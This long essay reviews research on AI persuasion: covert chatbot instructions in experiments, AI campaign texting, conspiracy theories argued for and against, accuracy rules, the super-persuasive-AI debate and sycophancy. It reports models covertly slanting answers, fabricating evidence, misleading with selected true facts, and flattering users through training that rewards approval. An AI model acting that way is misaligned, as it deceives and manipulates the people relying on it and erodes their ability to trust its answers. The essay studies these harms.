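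More mentions didn't clearly increase the effect. Velez and colleagues used participants' conversations from the first four weeks to predict how often the chatbot would have an opportunity to persuade them. The third of participants with the most predicted opportunities went on to have an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but the covert instruction had no more effect on the group with more opportunities.

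Timing also explains part of the tenfold gap between the two methods. The overt group rated UBI again as soon as the conversation ended, while most of the covert group had last seen a mention days or weeks before the final survey. Among people in the covert group whose conversations had offered an opening for UBI in the previous 24 hours, the effect was 0.099. These people may differ from the others, but the pattern is consistent with the effect fading over time. If about 40% of the overt effect lasted for a month, as in the large British study of political persuasion, the effect would fall to about 0.14, and one open argument would be about four times as effective as eight weeks of hints.

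### How long a hidden lean lasts

The rate of fading in that calculation comes from another experiment, because Velez and colleagues cancelled a follow-up survey on UBI when the first effect was so small. They do have follow-up results from an earlier side experiment on social media.

For about a week in July, the chatbot had hidden instructions either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. The researchers paid participants to discuss the subject with it. Those whose chatbot argued for social media ended up 0.168 standard deviations more favourable than the others (0.095 to 0.240). Three weeks later the difference was 0.101, and about nine weeks after the instructions ended it was 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero.

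In the side experiment, a hidden instruction had about five times as much effect when people were already talking about the topic, which suggests that secrecy does not explain the UBI chatbot's weak effect. The comparison is loose because the topics differ and the social media instruction was more forceful. It told the model to make the strongest case it could and to steer web searches towards favourable sources.

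One belief lasted better than the others. Eight weeks after the first survey, people whose chatbot had favoured social media were still about 0.1 standard deviations less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful. That was more than half of the original difference. This was one question out of five, and the researchers had not registered the analysis in advance, so the result may be a fluke. But people rarely check their beliefs about what scientists think, so a mistaken one could survive after they have forgotten the chatbot's arguments.

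### Getting people to listen

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, accepts that AI can persuade people, but thinks it is harder to get their attention, and harder still to change a view they already hold. Simon quotes an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues, which includes the cost of reaching people, that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model, compared with $100 by traditional methods. An AI conversation costs almost nothing to produce, so a saving of only a quarter to a half suggests that most of the money is spent on reaching people.

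Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, makes a similar argument and calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion". A canvasser, by contrast, has to make a case before the resident closes the door. Tadepalli adds that people who agree to take part probably don't hold their beliefs very strongly. This second point is less convincing, because participants sign up for a paid study, often without knowing which subject they will discuss.

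Campaign texting is a more direct test because it uses the kind of conversation that was so effective in the experiments. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns that used chatbots to text voters before the US congressional midterm elections of November 2026. The chatbots can hold thousands of conversations a day, recording what voters care about and sometimes trying to change their minds. According to Tadepalli, who cites CBS News, one campaign reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10 to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. Out of 100,000 voters, that is 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long conversations.

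These figures support the claim that attention is scarce, but they do not show that AI is bad at getting it, because Tadepalli gives no comparison with texts from human volunteers.

The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* explains that attention is especially scarce during a campaign because voters already receive so many messages. One more makes little difference, whether a person or an AI wrote it. AI content could have more influence where little other information circulates.

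The UBI experiment fits this argument with one qualification. Because the researchers paid participants, the chatbot had their attention for at least ten conversations in most weeks, but it did not have their attention on UBI. A company that owns a popular chatbot already has its users' attention, unlike a campaign that texts strangers, but it still has to steer them to its subject. If it pushes too hard, people notice, as they did when Grok repeatedly brought up South Africa.

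### The 2026 midterms

Tadepalli also argues from the election results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent most of it and lost badly. If AI messages had changed minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. But Tadepalli cites a Washington Post report that polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, similarly notes that James Talarico, one of the candidates most targeted by deepfakes, won the Senate race in Texas.

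The spending figure is reliable as a minimum. Tadepalli takes it from the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) credits it to a report by the journalism institute Poynter and adds that Republican-affiliated groups made 90% of the ads. In September, the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) had found 164 AI-generated ads, with just under $80 million spent on them, and called this an undercount.

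Drawing a conclusion about AI persuasion from these facts is much harder. The project's researchers found the ads by looking for news reports, AI disclaimers and visuals that looked AI-generated, so the total covers ads whose pictures or video an AI had made or altered. The experiments found that AI persuades by supplying many facts in a conversation, which a short video with a synthetic image does not do. An AI label may even put viewers off. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* cites a survey in which 85% of Americans expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms.

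Democrats used AI too, including Ace Parsi, a candidate in West Virginia who texted voters by chatbot. Nobody has published a count of such conversations by party, so it is unclear which party should have beaten its polls if the conversations persuaded voters.

The known AI ads also made up less than 3% of total advertising spending, which the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) puts at more than $7 billion. In late October, 93% of the ad spending in Georgia's Senate race favoured the Democrat, compared with a third in Texas, where the Democrat won anyway. Losing after outspending an opponent does not prove that a kind of advertising is ineffective, because by the same reasoning the Texas result would count against ordinary television ads.

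The polls don't isolate the effect of AI either. A poll already counts anyone who changed their mind before it was taken, so only very late persuasion could make a party beat its polls. Polls are also wrong when pollsters reach the wrong mix of people or misjudge who will vote. An error of four points in the Democrats' favour could easily hide half a point that AI had won for Republicans.

The election results are good evidence against AI having moved the national vote five points towards Republicans, because a Democratic victory that exceeded the polls would then have been surprising. They provide almost no evidence on whether AI moved the vote by a quarter of a point or not at all, because the same results would be about equally likely in either case. A campaign could learn much more by choosing at random which voters its chatbot texts and then surveying everyone on the list, including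 those who never replied.

### Influence operations

Governments that secretly try to sway foreign audiences have stronger motives and fewer scruples than most campaigns. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on operations from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. Tadepalli points out that the first report covered five operations and rated none above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Many operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

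This is decent evidence that making text easy to produce does not create an audience. It is weaker evidence about what AI can do now, because that first report describes operations that used models from 2024 or earlier. OpenAI can also report only the operations it catches, and one that attracted real followers by behaving like an ordinary account would be harder to catch than one whose accounts interacted only with each other.

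In a more recent domestic example, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that the chipmaker Nvidia should be free to sell to China. Tadepalli doubts that they changed anybody's mind. That may well be right, but it is only an impression, and people whose minds were changed would have little reason to say what changed them.

### When small effects matter

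Velez and colleagues accept that a shift as small as theirs could matter in a close election. If a campaign's chatbot texted a million voters, 1.7% replied, and one in 25 of those changed their vote, the campaign would gain 680 votes from people who would otherwise have voted for someone else. One in 25 is the proportion who reported changing their intention in the 2024 American experiment. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. Such margins are rare, however, and people who answer a campaign's texts may already support it.

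A company that controls a chatbot could reach far more people than a campaign could. Among ten million users, the experiment's estimate of one percentage point would amount to 100,000 people. But the interval for that estimate includes zero, and UBI was deliberately chosen as an easy subject. Velez and colleagues expect a smaller effect on views of a well-known candidate or a polarised issue.

They also think that covert influence would hurt a company's business. People in the covert group found the chatbot slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they did not trust it measurably less or send significantly fewer messages, though the weekly payment gave them a reason to stay.

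Outsiders could detect a new hidden instruction by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and watching for changes in its answers. This would work less well against a bias the model acquired in training, since there would be no earlier, neutral answers to compare. The experiment did not test that kind of bias, or a model that a company had trained to persuade.

The average effect was also small partly because the chatbot seldom had an opening, and users create openings when they ask about a subject. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026. About 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and only 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation, but 5.75% broadly touched on politics, public policy or social issues. An average user who has ten conversations a week would have one of these about every 12 days, although a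 minority of users probably has most of them. Velez and colleagues suspect that these are the people most engaged in politics, whose opinions are the hardest to change.

Health questions are different in every part of the formula. Leonard asked the clinic's chatbot about the blood test, so it did not have to raise the subject. He did not know the answer, so he had few counterarguments ready. And the change only had to last until he booked the test, which he might have done that afternoon. We can therefore learn very little from an experiment on UBI about how much a slanted answer would change his mind.

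It is harder to say what years of use would do. Suppose that each week of covert persuasion shifts someone's opinion by an amount *d*, and that a fraction *r* of the accumulated shift survives from one week to the next. After *n* weeks the total is:

$$d \times \frac{1 - r^n}{1 - r}$$

In the social media experiment, about 60% of the effect remained after three weeks, which corresponds to an *r* of about 0.84. At that rate, the total levels off, reaching three-quarters of its maximum in eight weeks. Years of passing remarks about UBI would raise the effect from 0.034 to only about 0.045.

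This is reassuring only if the new opinions keep fading at the same rate. They may not if people act on them, repeat them to friends or build other beliefs on them. Children may also have fewer settled beliefs for a chatbot to compete with. Velez and colleagues recruited from lists of registered voters and studied only adults.

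## Whether AI persuasion favours true beliefs

People who respond to evidence should be easier to persuade of true claims than of false ones, because true claims usually have more and better evidence behind them. AI lets anyone produce arguments very cheaply. If better arguments tend to be more persuasive, AI persuasion could make people's beliefs more accurate overall, even though some of its users are dishonest. That depends on people being able to tell real evidence from convincing imitations.

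### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories

The best support for the hope that AI persuasion favours true beliefs came in 2024, when Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published two experiments on people who believed conspiracy theories. Participants described a theory they believed and their reasons for believing it, and a chatbot then argued against those reasons. Belief fell by 0.79 standard deviations in one experiment and 1.15 in the other, and the reduction lasted. Earlier attempts to correct such beliefs had mostly had modest effects, especially on committed believers. Many researchers had concluded that people hold these beliefs to meet needs other than accuracy, such as showing loyalty to a group, and that counterevidence would hardly affect them.

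The chatbot might have succeeded for reasons unrelated to evidence. People may defer to a machine that seems impartial, or soften because it listens politely. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested these explanations by removing one feature at a time, in two experiments with 2,193 Americans. The effect survived when they did any of the following:

- told participants that the AI would try to change their minds
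- presented the exchange as a debate
- cut the AI's replies to about half their length
- told the AI to inform people rather than persuade them
- replaced the conversation with a single message that answered the person's reasons

The AI's effect on belief in the conspiracy theory shrank substantially only when researchers told the model to persuade without facts or arguments, although the model still said the theory was false. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found no sign that the AI became less persuasive when it was described as a human expert.

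Evidence can change even beliefs that are tied to prejudice. ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* reports an experiment with 1,224 Americans who endorsed such a theory. Some argued about it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, some talked to the model about working from home, and some only read that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory. Belief fell substantially more among those who argued about the theory, and those who started with an unfavourable view of Jews came to see them more favourably.

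*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that although conversations of this kind reduced false beliefs, they built no lasting skill at telling true claims from false ones. The AI argued for the accurate view in all these experiments, so none of them could show whether accuracy made it more persuasive.

### The same method in reverse

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue both for and against conspiracy theories. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a theory they were unsure about, rating it between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Starting with unsure people made the comparison fair, because committed believers differ from committed sceptics in many other ways. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as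 false and 2% as true.

The model was randomly assigned, with equal odds, to promote or debunk the theory. In every experiment except the third, its instructions allowed it to invent evidence for either side. One participant's confidence that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence for the claim.

Most people's beliefs moved much less than that, but about equally far in both directions. With a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed, promotion raised belief by an average of 13.6 points (95% confidence interval 12.2 to 15.1) and debunking lowered it by 12.1 (10.1 to 14.1). The difference could easily be due to chance. The ordinary GPT-4o gave similar results, and attempted to promote the theory in 97% of conversations.

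People also liked the misleading version at least as much as the honest one. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments as stronger (4.11 out of 5 against 3.84) and said it gave them more new information. They thought the two versions were about equally unbiased, but found the misleading one less adversarial. Costello and colleagues suggest that this may be because participants had chosen theories they found somewhat credible, so debunking the theories challenged their judgement while promoting them confirmed it.

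Truth did have an advantage in the largest changes in belief. Debunking moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while promotion moved only 7% that far. The scale probably accounts for some of this gap. Participants began at 55 on average, and someone who begins at 65 can fall by 40 points but cannot rise by 40. A rough calculation from the spread of starting points suggests that the scale would not explain the whole gap.

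People who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, in whichever direction the model argued, while people who used AI often changed theirs less. Political views made no reliable difference.

### Correcting the damage

Every participant whose model had promoted a theory then read that the AI might have lied, and talked to a new copy of the model that rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The participant whose belief about the chemicals had reached 99% ended at 10%.

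In the fourth experiment, people who had talked to a debunking model also had the follow-up conversation, and their belief stayed at its lower level. This suggests that people don't simply agree with whichever AI spoke last. The correction also told people what was wrong with the particular claims they had heard, which the failed warnings about biased writing assistants did not do.

The correction may not have fully undone the effect of the false case. People who heard the false case and then the correction ended 5.8 points below their starting point, whereas those who heard only the case against the theory ended 12.1 points below theirs. The gap may be because the correction was narrower than a full debunking, or because people still believed some of the false case.

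The bigger problem is that such a correction would be hard to make outside a study. The researchers knew who had been misled, had a transcript of every lie, and delivered the correction within minutes. If a campaign's chatbot misled a voter in a private conversation, probably nobody else would know what it had told them.

### What an accuracy rule stops

Preventing the lies would be better. In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues gave the ordinary GPT-4o the same task but told it to always use accurate and truthful arguments. The table compares the results with those of the other experiments. Another AI model with web access measured accuracy by checking the claims that supported the persuading model's side.

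| Model | Change in belief when promoting (points) | Change when debunking (points) | False claims when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

The rule requiring accuracy cut the effect of promotion by more than 60% without clearly weakening debunking, so it reduced persuasion mainly on the side that was usually wrong. In the large British study, instructions that made a model more persuasive often made it less accurate.

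The rule worked in two ways. In 14.8% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, the model did not do so. It often began to list accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in these conversations fell by an average of 14.4 points. The average for the remaining conversations must therefore have been about:

$$\frac{4.55 + 0.148 \times 14.4}{0.852} \approx 7.8$$

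When the model kept to its task under the rule against lying, it still raised belief by nearly 8 points, about two-thirds of the increase it achieved when it was free to lie. This figure may slightly overstate how far the rule fails, because the model probably kept to its task on the theories with the most true evidence behind them.

### What an accuracy rule lets through

A model arguing that aircraft spray mind-controlling chemicals could truthfully say that the CIA once gave people LSD without their knowledge, and that governments spray silver iodide from aircraft to make rain. Both facts are about as likely if the theory is false, so together they should hardly change anyone's mind. But they sound like evidence, and a person who doesn't know that the white trails behind aircraft are mostly ice has nothing to counter them with.

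The clinic's chatbot misled Leonard with true statements when it told him only the five findings in favour of the blood test. Costello and colleagues call this paltering. An accuracy rule would not prevent it, because the rule applies to each statement separately and every statement was accurate. The experiments suggest that paltering works well. In the quarter of conversations where the ordinary GPT-4o was most accurate, promotion raised belief by 11.5 points, almost the same as its overall average. Claude Opus 4.6, the most persuasive promoter among the newer models, also made far fewer false claims than Gemini or Grok, though three models are too few to establish a pattern.

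Only a rule about the overall impression an answer leaves can stop a model from paltering (misleading people with true statements), and a model can follow such a rule only if it has a view about which conclusions are true. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last experiment, behaved roughly as if it had such a view. When told to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused in 15.6%. Belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points among the people it was supposed to mislead. It had no special instruction to be accurate, so the behaviour came from its ordinary training. Claude, Gemini and Grok, which had also had safety training, tried to promote the theory in 88% to 97% of conversations.

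A model like this is a safeguard against people who want to spread falsehoods, but it gives its developer a lot of influence over which conclusions people hear. Some conspiracies are real, and in 1972 a cautious model might well have talked people out of believing in Watergate. The theories participants named included the idea that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory, which informed people have disagreed about for years. On a question like that, a model could present both cases and the strength of the evidence for each. This also requires judgement, but a wrong judgement would do less harm.

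### What people would say in public

Truth had a much clearer advantage when the researchers measured what people would tell others. Before and after the conversation, the 1,272 participants in the fourth experiment wrote a social media post about their theory and rated how likely they were to share it. For ethical reasons, nobody published their posts.

After debunking, the share of people who would post in support of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. Promoting the theory had little effect on what people would post, even though Claude, Grok and Gemini had all made people considerably more inclined to believe it. Claude and Grok raised the share who would post in support by just under 9 points, which could be due to chance, and Gemini raised it by even less.

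Costello and colleagues think that people are more careful about what they share than about what they privately believe, because spreading a falsehood can damage their reputation. Someone who has just talked to a debunking model also knows which objections a post would attract. The asymmetry appeared even among people whose belief had not moved in the AI's direction, so embarrassment seems to explain it better than conviction does. However, the posts were imaginary, and people may be less cautious among friends who already accept the theory.

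### A reason to distrust being persuaded

People in these experiments could not see whether their model had been instructed to promote or debunk the theory. A participant who later learns that the side was chosen at random, and that the same model would have argued the opposite just as fluently, would have a reason to distrust the experience of having been convinced, despite learning nothing new about the theory.

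Deller (2026), in *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, argues that all of us may soon be in a similar position. The argument, as the abstract and a reply by the philosopher Robin McKenna present it, runs roughly as follows:

1. AI will become far more persuasive than people within our lifetimes. Developers can train for persuasion, because people can tell when something has persuaded them.
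2. AI will not be reliably truthful. On hard questions, people often lack the knowledge to judge which answers are true, and so cannot train for truth in the same way.
3. AI will therefore produce many persuasive but bad arguments, whose conclusions are false or whose reasons do not support them. These will make up a large part of the persuasive arguments that people encounter.
4. The fact that an argument is persuasive will then no longer be a good sign that it is a good argument.
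5. This gives people an undercutting defeater for beliefs they formed because an argument persuaded them. Such beliefs are not knowledge, even when they are true.

The standard example of an undercutting defeater comes from the philosopher John Pollock. An object looks red, and then you learn that red lights are shining on it. You should stop relying on how it looks, but, as *Defeasible Reasoning in OSCAR* explains, you have no reason to think it isn't red.

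Deller's argument depends on how many persuasive arguments really are bad, because Deller does not claim that people should doubt every argument merely because it might be bad. Almost any belief might be mistaken, so on that reasoning nobody would know anything. *Defeater Goes External* makes the general point that a mere suspicion of error cannot defeat a belief, and that the grounds for doubt must be at least as strong as the grounds for the belief.

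Suppose someone encounters 100 persuasive arguments, 90 of which are good. AI then adds 400 equally persuasive arguments, only half of which are good. Now 290 of the 500 are good, or 58%, so finding an argument persuasive is only slightly better than a coin toss as a guide to whether it is good.

### Power or quantity

The AI arguments in that example did not have to be more persuasive than the old ones, which is McKenna's (2026) main objection in *Persuasive Capacity, Not Persuasive Power*. McKenna accepts the conclusion but thinks the first premise is an unnecessary gamble on future technology. If people with opposing aims all use AI to produce arguments merely as good as a capable human's, there will be huge numbers of arguments for conclusions that cannot all be true, and nobody will be able to examine more than a few.

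Both philosophers use the example of diamonds. Jewellers identified diamonds by how well they conduct heat until manufacturers began to mass-produce moissanite, which passes the same test. McKenna points out that the test failed because so many fakes could pass it, and that how well they passed made no difference.

Existing evidence fits this version better. AI lost its lead over elite debaters when researchers limited it to roughly human speed and length, which suggests that current models persuade more by quantity than by a special power over people. But the flood of arguments that McKenna describes can only persuade people who encounter it, and most AI arguments outside experiments seem to reach hardly anyone.

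The conspiracy experiments also allow a rough test of the fourth premise, which links persuasiveness to quality. On average, the model moved people about as far towards theories that were nearly all false as away from them, so a typical change of mind was a very poor guide to the truth. A change of 40 points or more was about 2.3 times as likely to come from debunking as from promotion. This likelihood ratio suggests that being very strongly persuaded is only weak evidence that the new belief is true, and weaker still after accounting for the limits of the scale.

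### How often models guess

The second premise, that AI will not be reliably truthful, looks weaker for plain facts than it did a year ago. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, asks them difficult factual questions and scores a wrong answer lower than an admission of ignorance. Its *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which introduced the test in November 2025, reported that all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one.

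Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest setting, answers 79% of questions correctly on the current version of the test, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. The model's net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67, so it must answer about 12% of the questions wrongly and decline, or only partly answer, the other 9%.

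The company's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right. For Fable 5.2 it is about 12 out of 21, or 57%, so when the model doesn't know something, it guesses more often than not. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates, at 4% on some settings, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, at 8%. A low rate does not show that a model knows much, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

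Someone deciding whether to believe an answer needs to know how often the model is right when it commits to one. For Fable 5.2 this is about 79 times out of 91, or 87%, and a source that is right that often on hard questions is worth taking seriously. But a listener can't tell which answers are guesses unless the model says so, which is why the difference between a rate of 57% and one of 4% matters.

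These results weaken the second premise without refuting it. They come from questions with an answer key, where developers can easily train for accuracy. Deller is more concerned with disputed questions in ethics and politics, where people cannot agree on what the correct answer is. The test also measures what models do when nobody wants them to lie, and whether a model tells the truth can depend much more on its instructions than on its knowledge. When Gemini 3 Pro, from the generation before the models that now guess least, was allowed to invent evidence for a conspiracy theory, 88.6% of its claims were false.

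### When the claims can be checked

An undercutting defeater removes only the support it targets. If someone believes a mathematical theorem because a chatbot's proof seemed convincing, learning that chatbots often produce convincing but faulty proofs should shake that belief. It should not if they have checked each step, because their belief then depends on the steps and not on who wrote them or why.

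Most arguments are less like proofs than this suggests. A further fact can easily undermine an argument from evidence, but not a valid proof with true premises. Leonard could check medical journals and confirm that all five findings about the blood test are correct. He would still put the probability at 0.97, because he had not found the five that the chatbot left out. To escape the defeater, he has to search for evidence on the other side or find a source that he has good reason to believe has weighed both sides.

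On moral and political questions, he may not be able to do even that. He can check what a policy costs, but not whether it is worth the cost. Deller's argument is strongest on these questions, where people also most often have to rely on whether an argument seems convincing.

How far someone should trust an argument depends heavily on its source. The proportion of bad arguments in the world is a stronger reason to distrust an anonymous post than to distrust a model that outsiders have tested and found hard to get to argue for false claims. A person who hears an argument against a conspiracy theory from GPT-5.2 has more reason to believe it than someone who hears the same argument from a model that would have taken either side, even if neither person has checked anything. But users usually see neither the model's instructions nor its test results, and participants' impressions of bias did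 not help them tell the two roles apart.

### Whether human arguments survive

McKenna also asks whether the argument proves too much. Intellectuals defend incompatible conclusions, so a fair proportion of their persuasive arguments must be bad. If that is enough for a defeater, nobody could learn anything by reading philosophy or political commentary, with or without AI. McKenna thinks Deller's best reply is that human arguments are scarce because they take effort to produce.

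Scarcity can only be part of the answer, because a reader who picks an argument at random from a small stock does no better than one who picks from a large stock of the same quality. But scarcity also gives people time to test the arguments they have. Opponents can reply to a book that took five years to write, and readers can learn which authors to trust. An author who is repeatedly wrong may lose their audience, while a campaign can replace a discredited chatbot persona in seconds. Part of the conclusion that McKenna finds unwelcome also seems right. A student who has read one brilliant philosopher on free will, and knows that equally brilliant ones disagree, should not be very confident.

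AI could also give readers less reason to trust human arguments. Once moissanite, which also passes the heat test for diamonds, became common, passing the test was weaker evidence that a stone was a diamond, even for real diamonds. Likewise, a reader who can't tell whether a person or a campaign's software wrote an article has the same reason to doubt it either way. Reliable labels showing which articles people wrote would help only if the arguments labelled as human are better on average.

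Deller proposes regulating persuasive AI and researching how to make it truthful. McKenna doubts that rules for individual products can solve a problem of overproduction. In an earlier article, *Sophistry on steroids?* (2025), McKenna worries most that a few powerful actors will come to dominate the "marketplace of arguments". People might then hear only one side instead of a flood of arguments on every side, and a few developers' decisions would have a very large effect. GPT-5.2 shows that a developer can build a model that persuades people mainly of what is true, but a developer who wanted to favour a false conclusion could presumably train a model to do that too.

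People can use AI to supply themselves with one-sided arguments. Deller warns that persuasive AI could worsen motivated reasoning, since anyone who wants to keep a belief can ask for the best case for it and immediately get a good one.

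## How agreement and reliance fix beliefs over repeated use

A sycophantic chatbot may argue for a user's belief even when the user only wanted to know whether it was true. It will support opposite beliefs in different users, so it doesn't necessarily push the public in any one direction, but it can make each user more certain of what they already thought.

### How training on approval produces agreement

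In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because it was too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains such updates. OpenAI starts with a model that can already predict text and trains it to imitate good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, reward signals score the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Separate signals measure qualities such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

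The weight of each training signal can decide which answer scores higher. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. The main signal scores a candid answer 8 out of 10 and a flattering one 6, while user approval scores them 5 and 9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the candid answer scores higher, 7.4 to 6.6. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.5 to 6.5, and over many such prompts the model learns to flatter.

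Something similar seems to have happened at OpenAI. A ChatGPT update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Besides praising people, the new model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI believes that the added signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment, and because it changed several things at once, it is unclear how much the buttons contributed.

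OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), concedes that the company focused too much on short-term feedback. People press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button just after reading an answer, but someone who follows bad business advice may not find out it was bad until months later.

OpenAI's checks before release had the same weakness. The small group of users who tried the update liked it, and none of the tests the company used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because users had responded well. It has since added tests for sycophancy.

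### What five agreements are worth

Suppose a user has a credence of 0.6 that their manager wants to push them out. They mention this in five conversations, and the chatbot agrees every time. The user treats each agreement as twice as likely if the claim is true. Their starting odds are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5, so they end with:

$$1.5 \times 2^5 = 48, \qquad \frac{48}{49} \approx 0.98$$

If the chatbot would have agreed no matter what the manager was doing, each agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the credence should still be 0.6. Even a more discerning chatbot would not have supplied five separate pieces of evidence, because it received no new information about the manager between conversations.

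*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) proves a more general result, using a model in which a user states a hypothesis and the chatbot produces examples that fit it, instead of examples drawn from the world. A user who takes these for a fair sample becomes steadily more confident in their original hypothesis. Across a large group of such users, the share who favour each hypothesis stays the same on average, so the conversations make people surer without making them right more often. This happens even to users who aren't biased or wishful, because they only need to be mistaken about where the examples came from, as Leonard was about the blood test.

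Batista and Griffiths had 557 people try to discover a rule about sets of three numbers, starting from the example 2-4-6. The rule was that all the numbers were even. After each guess, GPT-5.1 supplied another set that obeyed the rule. When the sets came from a random list, 29.5% of people found the rule. When the model had no special instructions about which sets to show, only 5.9% did, about the same as when it was told to confirm the person's guess (8.4%). The model without special instructions also raised people's confidence about as much as a deliberately sycophantic one.

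Someone who guesses "numbers going up by two" learns very little from 8-10-12. But offering an example that fits the guess is natural in such a game, so the ordinary model may not have been sycophantic. Only 14.1% of participants found the rule when the model chose sets that contradicted their guesses, so disagreement alone did not solve the problem.

### When the user suspects flattery

A user who knows that chatbots flatter people should give a chatbot's agreement less weight. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates users who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule to test whether this is enough to prevent such spirals.

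Each simulated user starts out 50% confident in a true claim, such as that vaccines are safe. In each of 100 rounds, the user states an opinion, and the chatbot replies with one of two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards the truth. An impartial chatbot picks one at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion the user just stated, and may make it up. Chandra and colleagues varied how often the chatbot was sycophantic, ran 10,000 conversations at each level, and counted those in which the user became at least 99% sure the claim was false.

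| | User assumes the chatbot is impartial | User knows it may be sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot may invent evidence | False certainty rises with sycophancy, reaching half of all conversations | Much rarer, and declines once most replies are sycophantic |
| Chatbot reports only true evidence | Rarer, but still rises with sycophancy | Rarer than for the trusting user, but still rises with sycophancy |

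A little evidence that happens to be misleading makes a trusting user more likely to state a false opinion. The chatbot supports it, so the user states it more often, and the loop continues. A suspicious user can break the loop if the flattery is frequent, because the replies then obviously follow the user's opinions. Occasional flattery is harder to spot. A chatbot that flatters by selecting true facts is even harder to catch, and it misled suspicious users more often than one that invented evidence.

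Suspicion protects people better than the paper's title might suggest. When a user who correctly understands how the chatbot works is 99% sure of something, they will be wrong only about 1% of the time. For someone who starts at even odds, this limits false certainty to about one conversation in 99, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy they thought possible. The trusting user lacks this protection because they calculate correctly but start from a false belief about the chatbot.

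Real people may not discount flattery as consistently as the simulated users do. But the simulated users get information only from the chatbot, while most real users can also ask a friend or read a newspaper.

### What flattering advice does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

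Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested the effect of such answers. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of the disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a critical model for eight turns. Afterwards, those who talked to the sycophantic model felt 1.03 points more in the right on a seven-point scale than those who talked to the critical one (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.26). They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise or make amends (0.22 to 0.75). The differences were larger in the imagined disputes.

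Participants rated the sycophantic model's answers 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Some called the model "objective" or "fair". People who believed a reply came from an AI trusted it less than people who believed a human had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

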